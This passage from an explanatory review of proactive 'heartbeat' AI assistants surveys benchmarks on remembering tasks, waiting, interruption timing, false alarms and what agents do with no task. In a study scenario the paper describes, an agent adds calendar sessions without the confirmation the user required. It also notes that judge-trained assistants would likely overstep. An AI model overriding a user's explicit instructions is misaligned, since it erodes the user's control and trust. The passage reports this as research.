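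Half-hourly nudges also raised the share of clock tasks caught from 46.4% to 60.4%. Across the clock and the other channels, the eight models together completed 42 more tasks on time but raised 290 more false alarms, about seven for each additional task. Each model averaged 61 false alarms per simulated week, compared with 25 without a heartbeat.

Half-hourly nudges lowered some models' scores and raised others. Qwen3-14B fell from 43.1% to 30.3%, and GPT-5.3-Codex from 78.9% to 71.0%. GPT-5.4 rose slightly, from 72.5% to 74.1%, and Qwen3-32B rose by six points. A developer therefore could not safely assume that a heartbeat tuned on one model would suit another.

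Checking more often was not enough either. The helpers together made 1,661 queries, over 15 times as many as the unaided models made, yet the coordinator caught only 5% of the tasks that needed a hidden channel other than the clock. A model also has to check the right channel at the right time and then work out what the result means for its tasks. In one half-hourly run, Qwen3-32B checked the clock at 11:00, when a routine medicine and a rescheduled errand were both due, but completed only the medicine task.

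### How much the optional heartbeat helped

The optional heartbeat has the best average, 5.1 points above no heartbeat, but most of that lead comes from Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% to 71.9% with it. The two larger Qwen3 models scored only 50.0% and 48.5% in the same setup, and Qwen3-8B scored about 40% with the automatic heartbeats.

Without Qwen3-8B, the other seven models average 62.6% with no heartbeat, 64.1% with the optional heartbeat and 65.0% with the ledger. The optional heartbeat's lead over no heartbeat shrinks to about 1.5 points, and the ledger comes first. Three of the seven did worse with the optional heartbeat than without it.

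A later experiment makes the jump look more like a fluke. In *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, Zhao and Wu (2026) ran Qwen3-8B through the same simulated week, both alone and with a structured store of intentions. It scored 39.8% alone, close to Liu and Gabriel's 42.0%, and 57.2% with the store, the best of the eight setups they tried on it. They did not rerun the optional heartbeat, so its 71.9% could be real. But each combination of model and setup in PM-Bench has only one score, from one week, so there is no way to tell how much the score would vary on a second run.

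It is also unclear how much the models used the heartbeat. The appendix defines the command for switching it on but gives no count of how often any model did so. Total queries rose only from 106 to 130, or three more per model over the week. A model that never switched the heartbeat on would have differed from the baseline only by an extra paragraph about monitoring in its prompt, and that paragraph might have helped on its own.

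The abstract credits the 65.1% to a GPT-5.4 agent, but in the paper's tables it is the average of all eight models with the optional heartbeat. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that setup, the highest score in the study. Zhao and Wu repeat 65.1% as the best published result, which makes their own 82.9% look like a bigger advance than it is.

The more basic limitation is that PM-Bench calls the model at all 80 steps in every setup, including the one with no heartbeat. That baseline already resembles an assistant that wakes about 11 times a day. A reactive assistant would have run only when the user wrote, and would have missed any cue that came and went between messages. PM-Bench therefore measures whether reminders to check help a model that is already running, and cannot show how much a heartbeat adds to a chat assistant.

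The week in PM-Bench also differs from real product use in other ways. The menu always shows the wording of each errand, which makes remembering easier. The prompt includes the line "If you are unsure, you may still act", which probably encourages false alarms, whereas OpenClaw's heartbeat prompt has an instruction to stay silent when nothing needs attention. The model also never writes to anyone. A false alarm in PM-Bench is a wrong choice from a menu, so the results don't show whether the same model would send its user needless messages.

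### Keeping a record of what is due

In PM-Bench, models with a to-do ledger raised the fewest false alarms but caught almost nothing on the hidden channels. Models with heartbeats caught more on those channels, but automatic heartbeats led to far more false alarms. A ledger helps a model keep track of what it has to do, while a heartbeat prompts it to look for cues, so the two might work well together. Liu and Gabriel did not test that combination, though products such as OpenClaw have both a heartbeat and a stored checklist.

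Two later projects keep better records of what the assistant intends to do. Zhao and Wu store each intention as a record with a trigger, an action and a status of pending, done or cancelled. The model fills in these fields from the text and judges whether an event has happened. Ordinary code compares clock times, marks finished tasks as done and excludes cancelled ones. With this store, Set-F1 rose from 67.7% to 82.9% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 4.2% to 66.2% for Gemma-E2B, a model small enough to run on a user's device. DeepSeek-Chat had missed four of the seven tasks carried over from an earlier day, and now missed none.

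Each record in Pro-Memory, the system that Bei and colleagues built, holds an objective, any condition attached to it, whether it applies once or repeatedly, and links to the messages that support it. When something new happens, the model rereads those messages and decides whether to act, wait or look something up. It can also decide that the action is no longer needed because someone has already done it or the user has withdrawn the request. The model chooses the action only then, so it can take account of what has changed.

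One example from PM-Bench is a call to an insurance desk at a set time. Two ordinary memory systems retrieved notes about the call whenever a related subject came up, and proposed making it before the set time. One of them proposed it again even after the user had cancelled it. Pro-Memory waited, then dropped the intention when the user cancelled the call.

Across the five models Bei and colleagues tested, Set-F1 averaged 47.9% without memory and 73.2% with Pro-Memory. Over the simulated week, Claude Haiku 4.5's false alarms fell from 46 to 6. Removing the links to supporting messages lowered Haiku's score by 8.5 points and more than doubled its false-alarm rate. Discarding unfinished intentions at each new event lowered its score by only about two points. At least for this model, rereading what the user had asked for mattered more than keeping a list of open intentions.

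Pro-Memory had an advantage over the other memory systems that the headline scores don't show. For Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it received feedback from the scorer after each simulated day and could use it on the following days, while the rival systems received none. In repeated runs on three models, Pro-Memory beat the best rival by an average of 3.9 points with this feedback and 1.9 points without it.

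The two teams also disagree about ordinary memory systems, which store past text and search it for relevant passages. Zhao and Wu found that DeepSeek-Chat did worse with each of the six they tried than it did without one. Bei and colleagues found that simple retrieval improved all five of their models. Differences in the no-memory baselines may explain some of this. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 52.2% in Bei and colleagues' test, while Llama 3.3 70B, an older and generally weaker model, scored 64.4% in Liu and Gabriel's. Bei and colleagues switched off extended reasoning, and they may have set up the conversation history differently. So although the papers use the same simulated week, comparing their scores is a poor way to judge whether newer models have better prospective memory.

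Bei and colleagues tested five models, none newer than GPT-5.4, although they used GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to help run their experiments. They also did not include a heartbeat setup.

In a second test, ProactiveBench, the agent has no assigned task. The test covers 233 events in coding and writing sessions, and another model judges whether each offer of help is welcome. Pro-Memory raised the average F1 score from 47.4% to 72.3%. With Pro-Memory, the judge still rejected between 32% and 44% of offers, depending on the model that made them.

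### Waiting for a page to change

PM-Bench moves straight from one step to the next, however long the gap between them, so the model never has to wait. *Tell me when*, a Microsoft research post from October 2025, argues that agents fail at waiting. An agent can read an inbox or look up a price, but it can't determine when to check.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks on ten imitation websites. While the agent watches, a script changes the site over ten minutes. In 38 tasks, the agent only has to notice something, such as a share price reaching $520, and tell the user. In 42, it also has to do something on the site, such as opening conversations to look for an attachment or applying for a job. In the remaining 20, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when time runs out. These 20 tasks directly test whether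 the agent stays silent when it should, which Set-F1 does not.

The researchers gave agents one of two tools for waiting. With the first, the model chose a number of seconds to sleep and then looked again. With the second, it described a condition in words, such as "a new email to arrive". Once a second, a program compared the page's text with an earlier copy, and it called the model only to judge new changes.

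| GPT-5.4 on SentinelBench | Sleep, then look | Wait for a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed, 10-minute version | 68 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 |
| Tasks passed, 40-minute version | 56 of 100 | 69 of 100 |
| Median cost per task | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time, 40-minute version | 38.9 seconds | 54.8 seconds |

The agents with the sleep tool tended to sleep for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all, which is why they cost so much. They also gave up too soon. In the ten-minute version, GPT-5.4 stopped early on 6 of the 20 tasks where nothing was going to happen, sometimes reporting that it had not found what the user wanted. With the other tool, it failed only one of those tasks. When Maldaner and colleagues stretched the tasks to 40 minutes, giving up too soon caused most of the failures with the sleep tool.

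A heartbeat guards against this failure. SentinelBench treats the whole watch as one run, so an agent that finishes early never resumes watching. With a heartbeat, a timer starts another run half an hour later, even if the model wrongly concluded that there was nothing left to do. However, a half-hourly check could not match reaction times of under a minute, and most of the ten-minute tasks would be over before it ran.

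On tasks that required the agent to act on the site, GPT-5.4 passed 50% with the condition tool, which waits for a visible change, and 60% with the sleep tool. The condition tool probably did worse because some of the information never appeared on the page being watched. For instance, the attachment in a chat was not visible until the agent opened the conversation.

Newer models did better overall. GPT-5.4 passed 75 tasks with the condition tool, while GPT-4o and Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model that runs locally, each passed 48. With the sleep tool, however, GPT-4o correctly kept quiet on all 20 tasks where nothing happened, and GPT-5.4 on only 14. As in TriggerBench, the older model missed far more of what it should have caught but raised fewer false alarms. Maldaner and colleagues also cite results from Gaia2, an earlier benchmark built on imitation phone apps. The best model there passed only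 8.5% of the tasks that depended on timing, and GPT-5 passed none, but the two sets of tasks are too different to compare directly.

Most of the conditions in SentinelBench are easy to state and stay true once they are met. For example, a project reaches 2,000 stars on a code-sharing site, or an email arrives and stays in the inbox. Maldaner and colleagues did not test brief opportunities, such as a share price that dips for a moment. They left conditions that call for judgment, such as "when any urgent bug reports come in", for future work. The user of a heartbeat assistant usually leaves that judgment to the model, often without naming the kind of event to look for.

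## Deciding whether a message is worth the interruption

Suppose a heartbeat fires at half past two and the model finds an email from the user's landlord about a form due at five. The model can't tell whether she has already sent it. A message would save her trouble if she has forgotten the form, but would only break her concentration if she has sent it.

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a rule for this kind of choice. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, described LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook email program. LookOut read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that she would want to schedule a meeting. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the probability, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

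The rule picks whichever option has the higher expected value for the user. Let p be the probability that she needs the message. Let a be what she gains from a message she needs, compared with silence, and b what she loses from a message she doesn't need. On average, sending the message gains her p × a and costs her (1 − p) × b. The assistant should therefore send it when

p × a > (1 − p) × b, which is the same as p > b / (a + b).

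If a = 9 and b = 1, the threshold is 0.1, so the message is worth sending even if it will probably be unnecessary. At night, an unnecessary message might wake her. If that raises b to 9, the threshold rises to 0.5. Horvitz similarly describes the threshold rising when a user is concentrating deeply on another task, because unwanted help then does more harm, and falling when the user is in a hurry, because missing out on help is then worse.

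The night-time figure leaves a at 9, as if she didn't mind being woken for a useful message. But an interruption is a burden whether or not the message is useful. Suppose the information is worth 10 to her, and the interruption takes away 1 by day and 9 at night. By day, a = 10 − 1 = 9 and b = 1, as before. At night, a = 10 − 9 = 1 and b = 9, so the threshold is 0.9 rather than 0.5. A developer who counts the interruption only when a message is unnecessary would wake people too often.

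### When to ask first

The option of asking adds a second threshold. Suppose an assistant can accept a meeting invitation on the user's behalf, and p is the probability that she wants the meeting. Accepting gains 9 if she wants it and loses 9 if she doesn't. Asking first gains only 7 if she wants it, because she has to read and answer the question, but loses only 1 if she doesn't. The expected value is 18p − 9 for accepting, 8p − 1 for asking, and 0 for doing nothing. The assistant should therefore do nothing if p is below 0.125, ask if p is between 0.125 and 0.8, and accept without asking if p is above 0.8.

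LookOut's questions interrupted the user only slightly because she was already at her screen, reading email. In one mode, an animated character asked the question, waited, and if she didn't respond, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A heartbeat assistant's question arrives as a notification on the user's phone, so it interrupts her about as much as an alert would. Asking first is therefore useful before an action that is hard to undo, but there is little point in asking whether she wants to hear some news.

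The answers to other questions become useful only later. A user who dislikes crowded events may never mention it, and her assistant may then accept an invitation to one while she is offline. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask about such preferences in advance. Eight models worked on everyday tasks with 20 simulated users, who had 284 hidden preferences in total. The users then went offline, and each model was given new tasks that depended on those preferences.

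The models were 62 to 77 percentage points more accurate on the later tasks when the researchers told them the relevant preference than when they had to find it out for themselves. Prompting the models to ask closed at most 15.5% of that gap. But the main score counts only the later tasks, so it doesn't penalize a model for asking the user too many questions.

### Now, later or never

LookOut decided whether to offer help with the email on the screen. A heartbeat assistant gets another chance at the next wake-up, so it has to choose between sending a message now, sending it later and never sending it. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that act unasked, build this into the rule. They define the value of silence to include everything the agent might still do afterwards:

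Δ = (value of the best message or action now) − (value of staying silent now and choosing well later).

The agent should message the user only if Δ is above zero. For example, an email arrives at 03:00 reporting that the railway has cancelled the user's 09:00 train. The model estimates a 0.6 probability that she needs a message about it. In this example, a is 9 throughout, while b is 9 at 03:00 and 1 at 07:00.

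- Send now: 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 9 = 1.8.
- Send at 07:00: 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.0.
- Never send: 0.

The simple rule favours waking her, because 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.5, but waiting is worth much more. The value of waiting rises slightly, to 5.4, if the model can see by seven whether she has already rebooked, because it can then skip an unnecessary message.

If the cancelled train was due to leave at five, a message at seven would be useless. Sending now would be best at p = 0.6, but at p = 0.4 it would have a value of −1.8, so the assistant should never send the message. OpenClaw's active hours, which stop the heartbeat at night, would work well for the nine o'clock train but badly for the five o'clock train.

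### Rare needs and false alarms

Usually, nothing needs the user's attention when the assistant wakes. Suppose it wakes 48 times a day and there is a real need at only one of those wake-ups. If it detects a real need 90% of the time and raises a false alarm at 5% of the other wake-ups, it sends an average of 0.9 warranted messages and 47 × 0.05 = 2.35 unwarranted ones a day. Only about 28% of its messages are warranted, even though it makes the right decision at almost 95% of wake-ups.

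| Real needs | False alarm rate | Messages sent | Share warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 5% | 3.25 a day | 28% |
| One a day | 1% | 1.37 a day | 66% |
| One a week | 5% | 17.65 a week | 5% |
| One a week | 1% | 4.25 a week | 21% |

Messages can be worth sending even if most are false alarms. With a = 9 and b = 1, the messages in the first row give the user a benefit of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 a day, while the false alarms do 2.35 of harm. For someone with one real need a week, the same assistant does more harm than good, because the benefit is 8.1 a week and the harm is 16.75. By the same reasoning, PM-Bench's half-hourly nudges, which produce about seven false alarms for each additional task completed, would be worth sending only if the benefit of a completed task were more than about seven times the harm of a false alarm.

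These calculations assume that the tenth false alarm is as disruptive as the first and that the user still reads everything. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes alert fatigue, in which people ignore or switch off a system that raises too many false alarms. If the user in the first row ignored half her messages but still had to glance at each one, the daily gain would fall to 4.05 while the loss from interruptions stayed at 2.35.

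### How people respond to interruptions

*When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey on the timing of help from always-on assistants, describes two groups of researchers who have studied the drawbacks of interruptions and seldom cite each other. The first group developed rigorous accounts of these drawbacks between 1999 and 2017, when assistants could do little. The second has worked with capable assistants since 2024 but has studied the drawbacks piecemeal, with some papers counting false alarms and others looking at mental effort, social awkwardness or computing time.

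The older research compared interruptions at different moments in a task and studied how people returned to work afterwards. *ProAgentBench* cites it for the finding that people need extra mental effort to resume a task and remember where they were. One of the papers it cites, from 2008, is subtitled "more speed and stress". A developer who measured only how fast people finished their work could therefore miss the harm.

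LookOut's timing came from a study in which Horvitz and his team recorded how long several users spent on an email before opening the scheduling tool themselves. Users waited longer with longer emails, but the wait followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off at a matter of seconds. LookOut used this to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading, and it could learn an individual user's pace. Such timing requires access to what the user is doing, which a heartbeat assistant usually doesn't have.

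The way an assistant makes contact also affects how intrusive it seems. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent that listens to group discussions and corrects mistakes. In one part of the study it spoke without asking, and in another it raised a virtual hand and waited for permission. The average rating for "not intrusive" was 3.57 when it spoke without asking and 4.70 when it raised a hand. Ratings of its timing hardly differed. The raised hand always came second, so participants may have rated it higher because they had got used to the agent, but they also preferred the raised hand when asked to choose. LookOut had a similar option in 1999, which showed a red check mark on its icon when it would have offered help. An assistant on a phone could put a badge on its app icon for minor news and keep notifications for urgent matters.

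*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 30 students and professionals familiar with AI agents judged written scenarios. Participants accepted correct help 26.7% of the time when it competed with their current work. They accepted help 97.8% of the time when the agent worked while they were away, even though they would have to correct the result the next morning. In another scenario, the help needed only ten minutes of review and threatened no deadline, yet 64.4% still preferred the agent to do it later. An agent can therefore do the work at one time and message the user at another, for instance by drafting a summary at night and mentioning it at breakfast.

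The same study looked at trust over a simulated week. In one scenario, a user tells the agent always to get her confirmation before adding study sessions for her language class to her calendar. It asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking, at a time when she is free. Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale. Average trust fell by 1.86 points when an agent went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, and rose by only 1.27 points after the opposite change. When an agent respected the user's wishes, ignored them, then respected them again, trust ended at 3.43, down from 4.43 at the start.

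These participants were judging an agent that overstepped its instructions, which is more serious than sending a needless message. But if false alarms damage trust in a similar way, b should include both the immediate annoyance and the help that the user will turn down in future. The participants also read about a week of messages without being interrupted by them, so they may have been more or less patient than people who receive such messages.

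### How well models judge the moment

*ProAgentBench* gives a model a record of the previous five minutes of someone's computer use and tests whether it can decide when to offer help. The data comes from more than 500 hours of recordings, with screenshots taken every second, from volunteers who were mostly students. The researchers divided the recordings into 28,528 events, mainly by when the person switched applications, and 7,222 of them involved an AI chatbot. The benchmark treats the moments when someone turned to a chatbot as moments when they needed help.

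The researchers chose the other test moments to resemble the moments of need, so that models could not score well just by spotting idle time. The published scores imply that about half the test moments were moments of need, so readers can calculate how often each model raised a false alarm and compare the models with a trivial program that always offers help.

| Prompted without examples | Accuracy | Needs detected | False alarm rate (calculated) | F1 |
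|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always offer help | 50% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.9% | 96.2% | 86% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 85.7% | 71% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3% | 93.4% | 75% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.4% | 81.1% | 52% | 69.5% |

Measured by F1, the same kind of score as PM-Bench's Set-F1, none of these models beats a program that always sends a message by more than about three points. If DeepSeek-V3.2 woke 48 times a day, with one real need among those wake-ups, and judged them no better than it did in the test, it would send about 25 messages a day, about 3% of them warranted. It would probably do better on a real day, because most wake-ups are easier to judge than the test's deliberately difficult moments.

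Telling the models to reason step by step before answering did not reliably improve their results. Some became even more inclined to offer help, while Qwen3-VL-8B detected only 17.1% of needs, down from 94.4%. The researchers noticed that reasoning often led a model to speculate about problems the user might have later instead of judging what they needed at the time.

Llama 3.1 8B reached 74.0% accuracy after training on 741 examples of real behaviour from the recordings, compared with 62.1% after training on the same number of artificial examples. The scores still imply that the model trained on real behaviour would offer help at nearly half the moments when nobody had turned to a chatbot. The models tested are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

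Artificial examples may work less well partly because people's needs come in bursts. The volunteers tended to use chatbots several times in quick succession and then not for a long while. The researchers measured this with a burstiness score, (σ − μ) / (σ + μ), where μ is the average gap between uses and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Perfectly regular use scores −1, and the volunteers scored 0.787. When the researchers gave a language model the same possible moments and had it choose when a person would use a chatbot, its choices were far more evenly spaced, scoring 0.166. An assistant that wakes every half hour would probably do better if it raised its estimate of the user's need during a burst.

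The benchmark's definition of a need is also questionable for this purpose. At every moment of need in the recordings, the person was already asking a chatbot for help, so a reactive assistant would have been enough. The recordings don't show needs that the user hasn't noticed, such as the landlord's email.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, use a small neural network instead of a large language model to decide when to offer help. They represent a person's activity as a graph in which each event, such as an edit or a web search, connects to the files, pages and applications involved. The network passes information along these connections and estimates whether the latest event calls for help. If the estimate is at least 0.5, a language model writes the suggestion. The network has 1.16 million trainable parameters and uses a ready-made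 text encoder with 109 million more.

The researchers compared nine methods of making the decision, using desktop activity from the earlier *Proactive Agent* project. They scored each by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random moment that calls for help above a random one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | AUC for moments that call for help | Time per check on a server |
|---|---|---|
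| Graph network | 0.738 | 11 milliseconds |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained to answer yes or no | 0.668 | 40 milliseconds |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to answer yes or no | 0.644 | 79 milliseconds |
| Hand-written rule | 0.585 | under 0.001 milliseconds |
| Qwen3-0.6B, which writes a suggestion or leaves it blank | 0.505 | 3,927 milliseconds |

The last method is the closest to a heartbeat, where the model writes either an alert or a silence marker. It did no better than guessing, but its model was tiny. The largest language model in the comparison has only 8 billion parameters, so the table shows that a small specialist model beats small language models. A frontier model might rank the moments better, but the comparison didn't include one.

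Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment that did include stronger models. With the graph network in control, the quality of suggestions improved for all 14 language models, by an average of 16.7 points of F1. Qwen3-8B gained 46.0 points, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 17.6 and GPT-5.4 only 3.1. Most of the improvement came from a rewritten prompt and the list of relevant files and pages that the network gives the language model, rather than from better timing. When the researchers kept the list and the prompt but asked for a suggestion at every event, the average score fell by just 3.2 points. An automatic judge scored the suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how users would have felt about the additional ones.

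The time saved depends on how often the assistant checks. An earlier demonstration that Liu and colleagues mention checks every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour, and at that rate a fast first stage clearly saves time. A heartbeat checks only twice an hour, so the saving is smaller. A small network could still decide which wake-ups are worth a call to an expensive model, if someone trained it on inboxes and calendars instead of desktop activity.

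Oh and colleagues tested the strongest models, using a simulation with ten scenarios that each last seven to ten simulated days. Another language model plays the users. The researchers ran nine models inside three agent programs, including OpenClaw, in 23 combinations. They scored the quality of the work out of 100. A second score measured how often the agent did urgent work first and postponed work that would get in the user's way. A third measured how often it went as far as the user wanted, whether that meant preparing something quietly, suggesting it or carrying it out.

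Claude Opus 5 did best, with 65.1 for quality, 51.7% for scheduling and 52.4% for going as far as the user wanted. Every other model scored below 20% for scheduling. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol more time to reason raised its quality score from 50.0 to 58.9, but its scores for respecting the user's wishes levelled off. Across all runs, the quality of the work correlated only weakly with good timing (0.31), so developers can't assume that a more capable model will have better timing.

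The program around the model also affected timing. Opus 5's scheduling score rose by 21.1% when the researchers moved it from Claude Code, a coding agent, to OpenClaw. That score measures when an agent does its work, including whether it competes with the user for computing power, so it is only indirect evidence of when the agent would send a message.

### Where the numbers would come from

Horvitz's rule needs a probability, and a model can rank moments fairly well while getting the probabilities badly wrong. Liu and colleagues measured the average gap between each method's predicted probability and how often help was called for. The gap was about 33 percentage points for the graph network and 59 or more for the language models. In the example at the start of this section, the day and night thresholds were 40 points apart, a difference that means very little when the probabilities have errors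 this large.

Most heartbeat assistants never produce a probability. OpenClaw's model outputs either a message or a silence marker, and its training and prompt set the threshold implicitly. A user who wants fewer messages can write "only for urgent things" in the checklist, but she can't directly change the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. LookOut let users change its thresholds, either by entering their own values for the possible outcomes or by setting the two probabilities above which it would ask or act.

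Tang, Cao and colleagues point out that the same probability of need can justify a good message and rule out a bad one, so the model also has to estimate the value of what it is about to write. If the landlord's form is due at five, "the form is due at five, and here it is" is more valuable than "you have an email from your landlord". They also require recorded consent before the agent acts, however large the expected gain, and a habit of accepting suggestions does not count as consent. Adding study sessions without confirmation would break this rule even if the user needed every one of them.

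The assistant can improve all these estimates by learning from how the user reacts, such as whether she opens a message, dismisses it or replies "stop telling me this". Tang, Cao and colleagues argue that such feedback is one-sided, because the assistant can record her rejection of a bad message but usually records nothing when it stays silent and she needed help. On a day with 48 wake-ups and three messages, feedback covers only three decisions, and she could have needed help at any of the other 45.

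Training on acceptance alone favours messages that are easy to accept. A note that it will rain this afternoon annoys almost nobody, so a model rewarded for each accepted message would learn to send many of them. A warning that the user is about to miss a tax deadline may be less welcome but far more useful. Tang, Cao and colleagues treat acceptance, engagement and trust as evidence that someone has to interpret, and advise against maximising them automatically.

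Oh and colleagues also found a problem with using another language model to judge the messages. Their automatic judges gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.60 out of 5 for apparent competence and 4.72 for how understandable it was, although it went as far as the user wanted only about half the time. The judges' trust ratings closely followed the quality of the work (a correlation of 0.70), whereas human participants lost trust sharply after a single overstep, even when the work was correct. An assistant trained to score well with such a judge would probably overstep too often.

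One argument is that this lack of a good measure holds the field back. Health researchers have already solved a version of the problem. Their phone apps decide at random, at each suitable moment, whether to send a prompt, and the researchers then compare what people do next. For an app that encourages exercise, the outcome could be the number of steps in the following half hour. Because the prompts are sent at random, the difference in steps measures their effect, and the app can learn when prompts work.

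A general assistant has no agreed and tested outcome for judging its messages. The right result might be a signed form, a cancelled trip or a user who learns something but takes no action. An concludes that without such an outcome, there is no shared reward for training an assistant's timing. The survey proposes a benchmark that explicitly penalizes interruptions. In a trial on 131.5 hours of seeded labels with automatic scoring, the proposed measures distinguished between several reference strategies. This is a useful first check, but people would still have to confirm that they prefer the strategies that score better.

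Some researchers have started to collect people's preferences about when an assistant should speak. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) keeps an assistant's contribution to a group chat fixed, varies when it appears, and compares the timing with the judgments of the people in the chat. *FLUID* (2026) studies assistants that guide people through a task, and gives each piece of help its own time window. The window opens after the user finishes speaking or at the first sign of need, and closes when the help would no longer be useful. Help given within the window gets a graded score, and help given outside it gets no credit. The researchers checked the windows in a human study that separated timing from content.

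These measures address part of An's objection, because they rest on human judgment and allow for more than one right moment. But they measure whether the timing suits people, and a well-timed message can still be pointless. They also concern help during a conversation or task, when the person is present. With a heartbeat, a good moment and a bad one may be hours apart, and the user may not find out until the next day what she missed because the assistant stayed silent.

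Horvitz's paper offers a more modest answer, which is to let users or designers set the thresholds directly, without calculating any values. Someone could then adjust the thresholds by trial and error and use a heartbeat assistant sensibly without a validated outcome. This would not help a developer determine whether this month's model has better judgment than last month's, or provide training data for the next one.

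A developer could also borrow the health researchers' method and withhold a random share of the messages that the model would otherwise send. If users who didn't get a message usually found out in time anyway, the message was probably unnecessary. Tang, Cao and colleagues would allow such experiments only where they are ethical and safe. Withholding a restaurant recommendation does little harm, but withholding a message about the landlord's deadline could cost the user money. The experiment would therefore produce mostly data about trivial messages and very little about the urgent ones, which are the main reason to run a heartbeat.

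## What a model does when it is woken with no task

Nothing is due at most wake-ups, but the model still has to output something. It may output only the silence marker. It may tidy its records, for example by merging two notes about the same dentist's appointment. It may invent work or repeat old work, for example by drafting a second reply to the landlord. Or it may write about its own activity, for example in a diary entry on how it spent the afternoon.

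Developers use the prompt to influence which of these outcomes occurs. OpenClaw's instruction not to infer or repeat old tasks and Hermes's guard against invented work both push the model towards silence. But OpenClaw still runs the model with no stated task when the user has no checklist. A few researchers have studied such runs by deliberately leaving out the task.

### Agents told to do what they want

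For *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran 18 trials, three with each of six models. Each trial had ten cycles, and each cycle was roughly equivalent to one run of a heartbeat assistant. The program started each new cycle as soon as the previous one ended, without a timer, and passed along the model's last output as a private note. The model could save and search memories, and it could message a human operator, who normally replied only when asked.

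Szeider sorted the trials into three patterns:

| Model | Built a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one o3 trial, the model started with ant colonies and went on to design a search algorithm with "negative pheromones" that mark bad routes. It wrote a Python program to test the idea, though it couldn't run code, and spent the last cycle looking for bugs in the program. In one Gemini trial, the model predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its own notes first and then described the failed prediction as an exciting discovery. Opus moved from the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship with every plank replaced is still the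 same ship, to its own identity.

The prompt probably caused some of this. It described the model as "an autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration", told it that it existed in cycles, and instructed it to choose what to explore. It did not mention the option of doing nothing, and every final output started another cycle. A model that followed the prompt had little to explore except its memory store and its own situation, so it was likely to write about itself. The operator also contributed. When Opus asked about the "win condition" of their exchange, the operator replied that it was not an infinite game, "since I'm mortal", and Opus ended the trial by reflecting on finitude.

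But all six models received the same prompt, so the prompt cannot explain why GPT-5 built things and Opus philosophised. Szeider suggests that training gave GPT-5 and o3 a strong bias towards completing tasks. Three trials per model are too few to show how strong such a bias is. If Opus philosophised only half the time, it would still have a one in eight chance of doing so in all three trials. Szeider also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, between 0 and 0.2. Low temperatures make repeated trials more alike, though Grok still produced all three patterns at 0.

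No model asked for more capabilities in any of the trials, and none tried to keep running after the session. The models could have asked the operator for more tools, but they had no tool for keeping themselves running, so the fact that none tried is weak evidence that they would not try if they had one.

### The same freedom in an office full of files

A heartbeat assistant has an inbox, a calendar and notes, which gives it more to work on than Szeider's agents had. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested agents in four simulated offices: a city budgeting round, hospital ward planning, a college course catalogue and waterway monitoring. Each office was a set of files in which the researchers had planted unfinished work, such as a review awaiting a decision or a gap in the records. The files changed only when the agent changed them.

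Ten models received open prompts such as "Do what you want" or "You have no assigned task" in 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns each. Most of the models were small or more than a year old, so the results may not apply to the frontier models of late 2026.

The agents read the office's records in 96.9% of these runs, but in 80.3% they wrote no file and kept going until they ran out of turns or time. In another 2.7%, they read at least five files and then stopped without writing anything. In 6.3%, they wrote only filler, such as a file containing "hello world". In 9.3%, they wrote something accurate and specific to the office, and in 1.4% they wrote something that contradicted the records.

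The 80.3% therefore looked silent from the outside but were still active. In one run, Mistral Small repeated the same actions for 50 turns and on the last turn reread the file it had opened on the first. Across the whole experiment, the agents spent more than a quarter of all turns rereading files. They could have ended their runs early with a "finish" command, but most did not. A heartbeat that behaved like this would not disturb the user but would still cost money, which is one practical reason to offer the model a silence marker and tell it when to use it.

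Kozachek and Srivastava also ran the same models in a nearly empty folder. They counted how often each model produced a file or set itself a task:

| Model | Nearly empty folder | Office files |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 98.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 18.3% |
| Mistral Small | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0.6% |

The busiest models were not the most useful. Apertus wrote only filler in about half of its office runs. In a typical run, Llama created four empty folders and wrote the same placeholder file three times.

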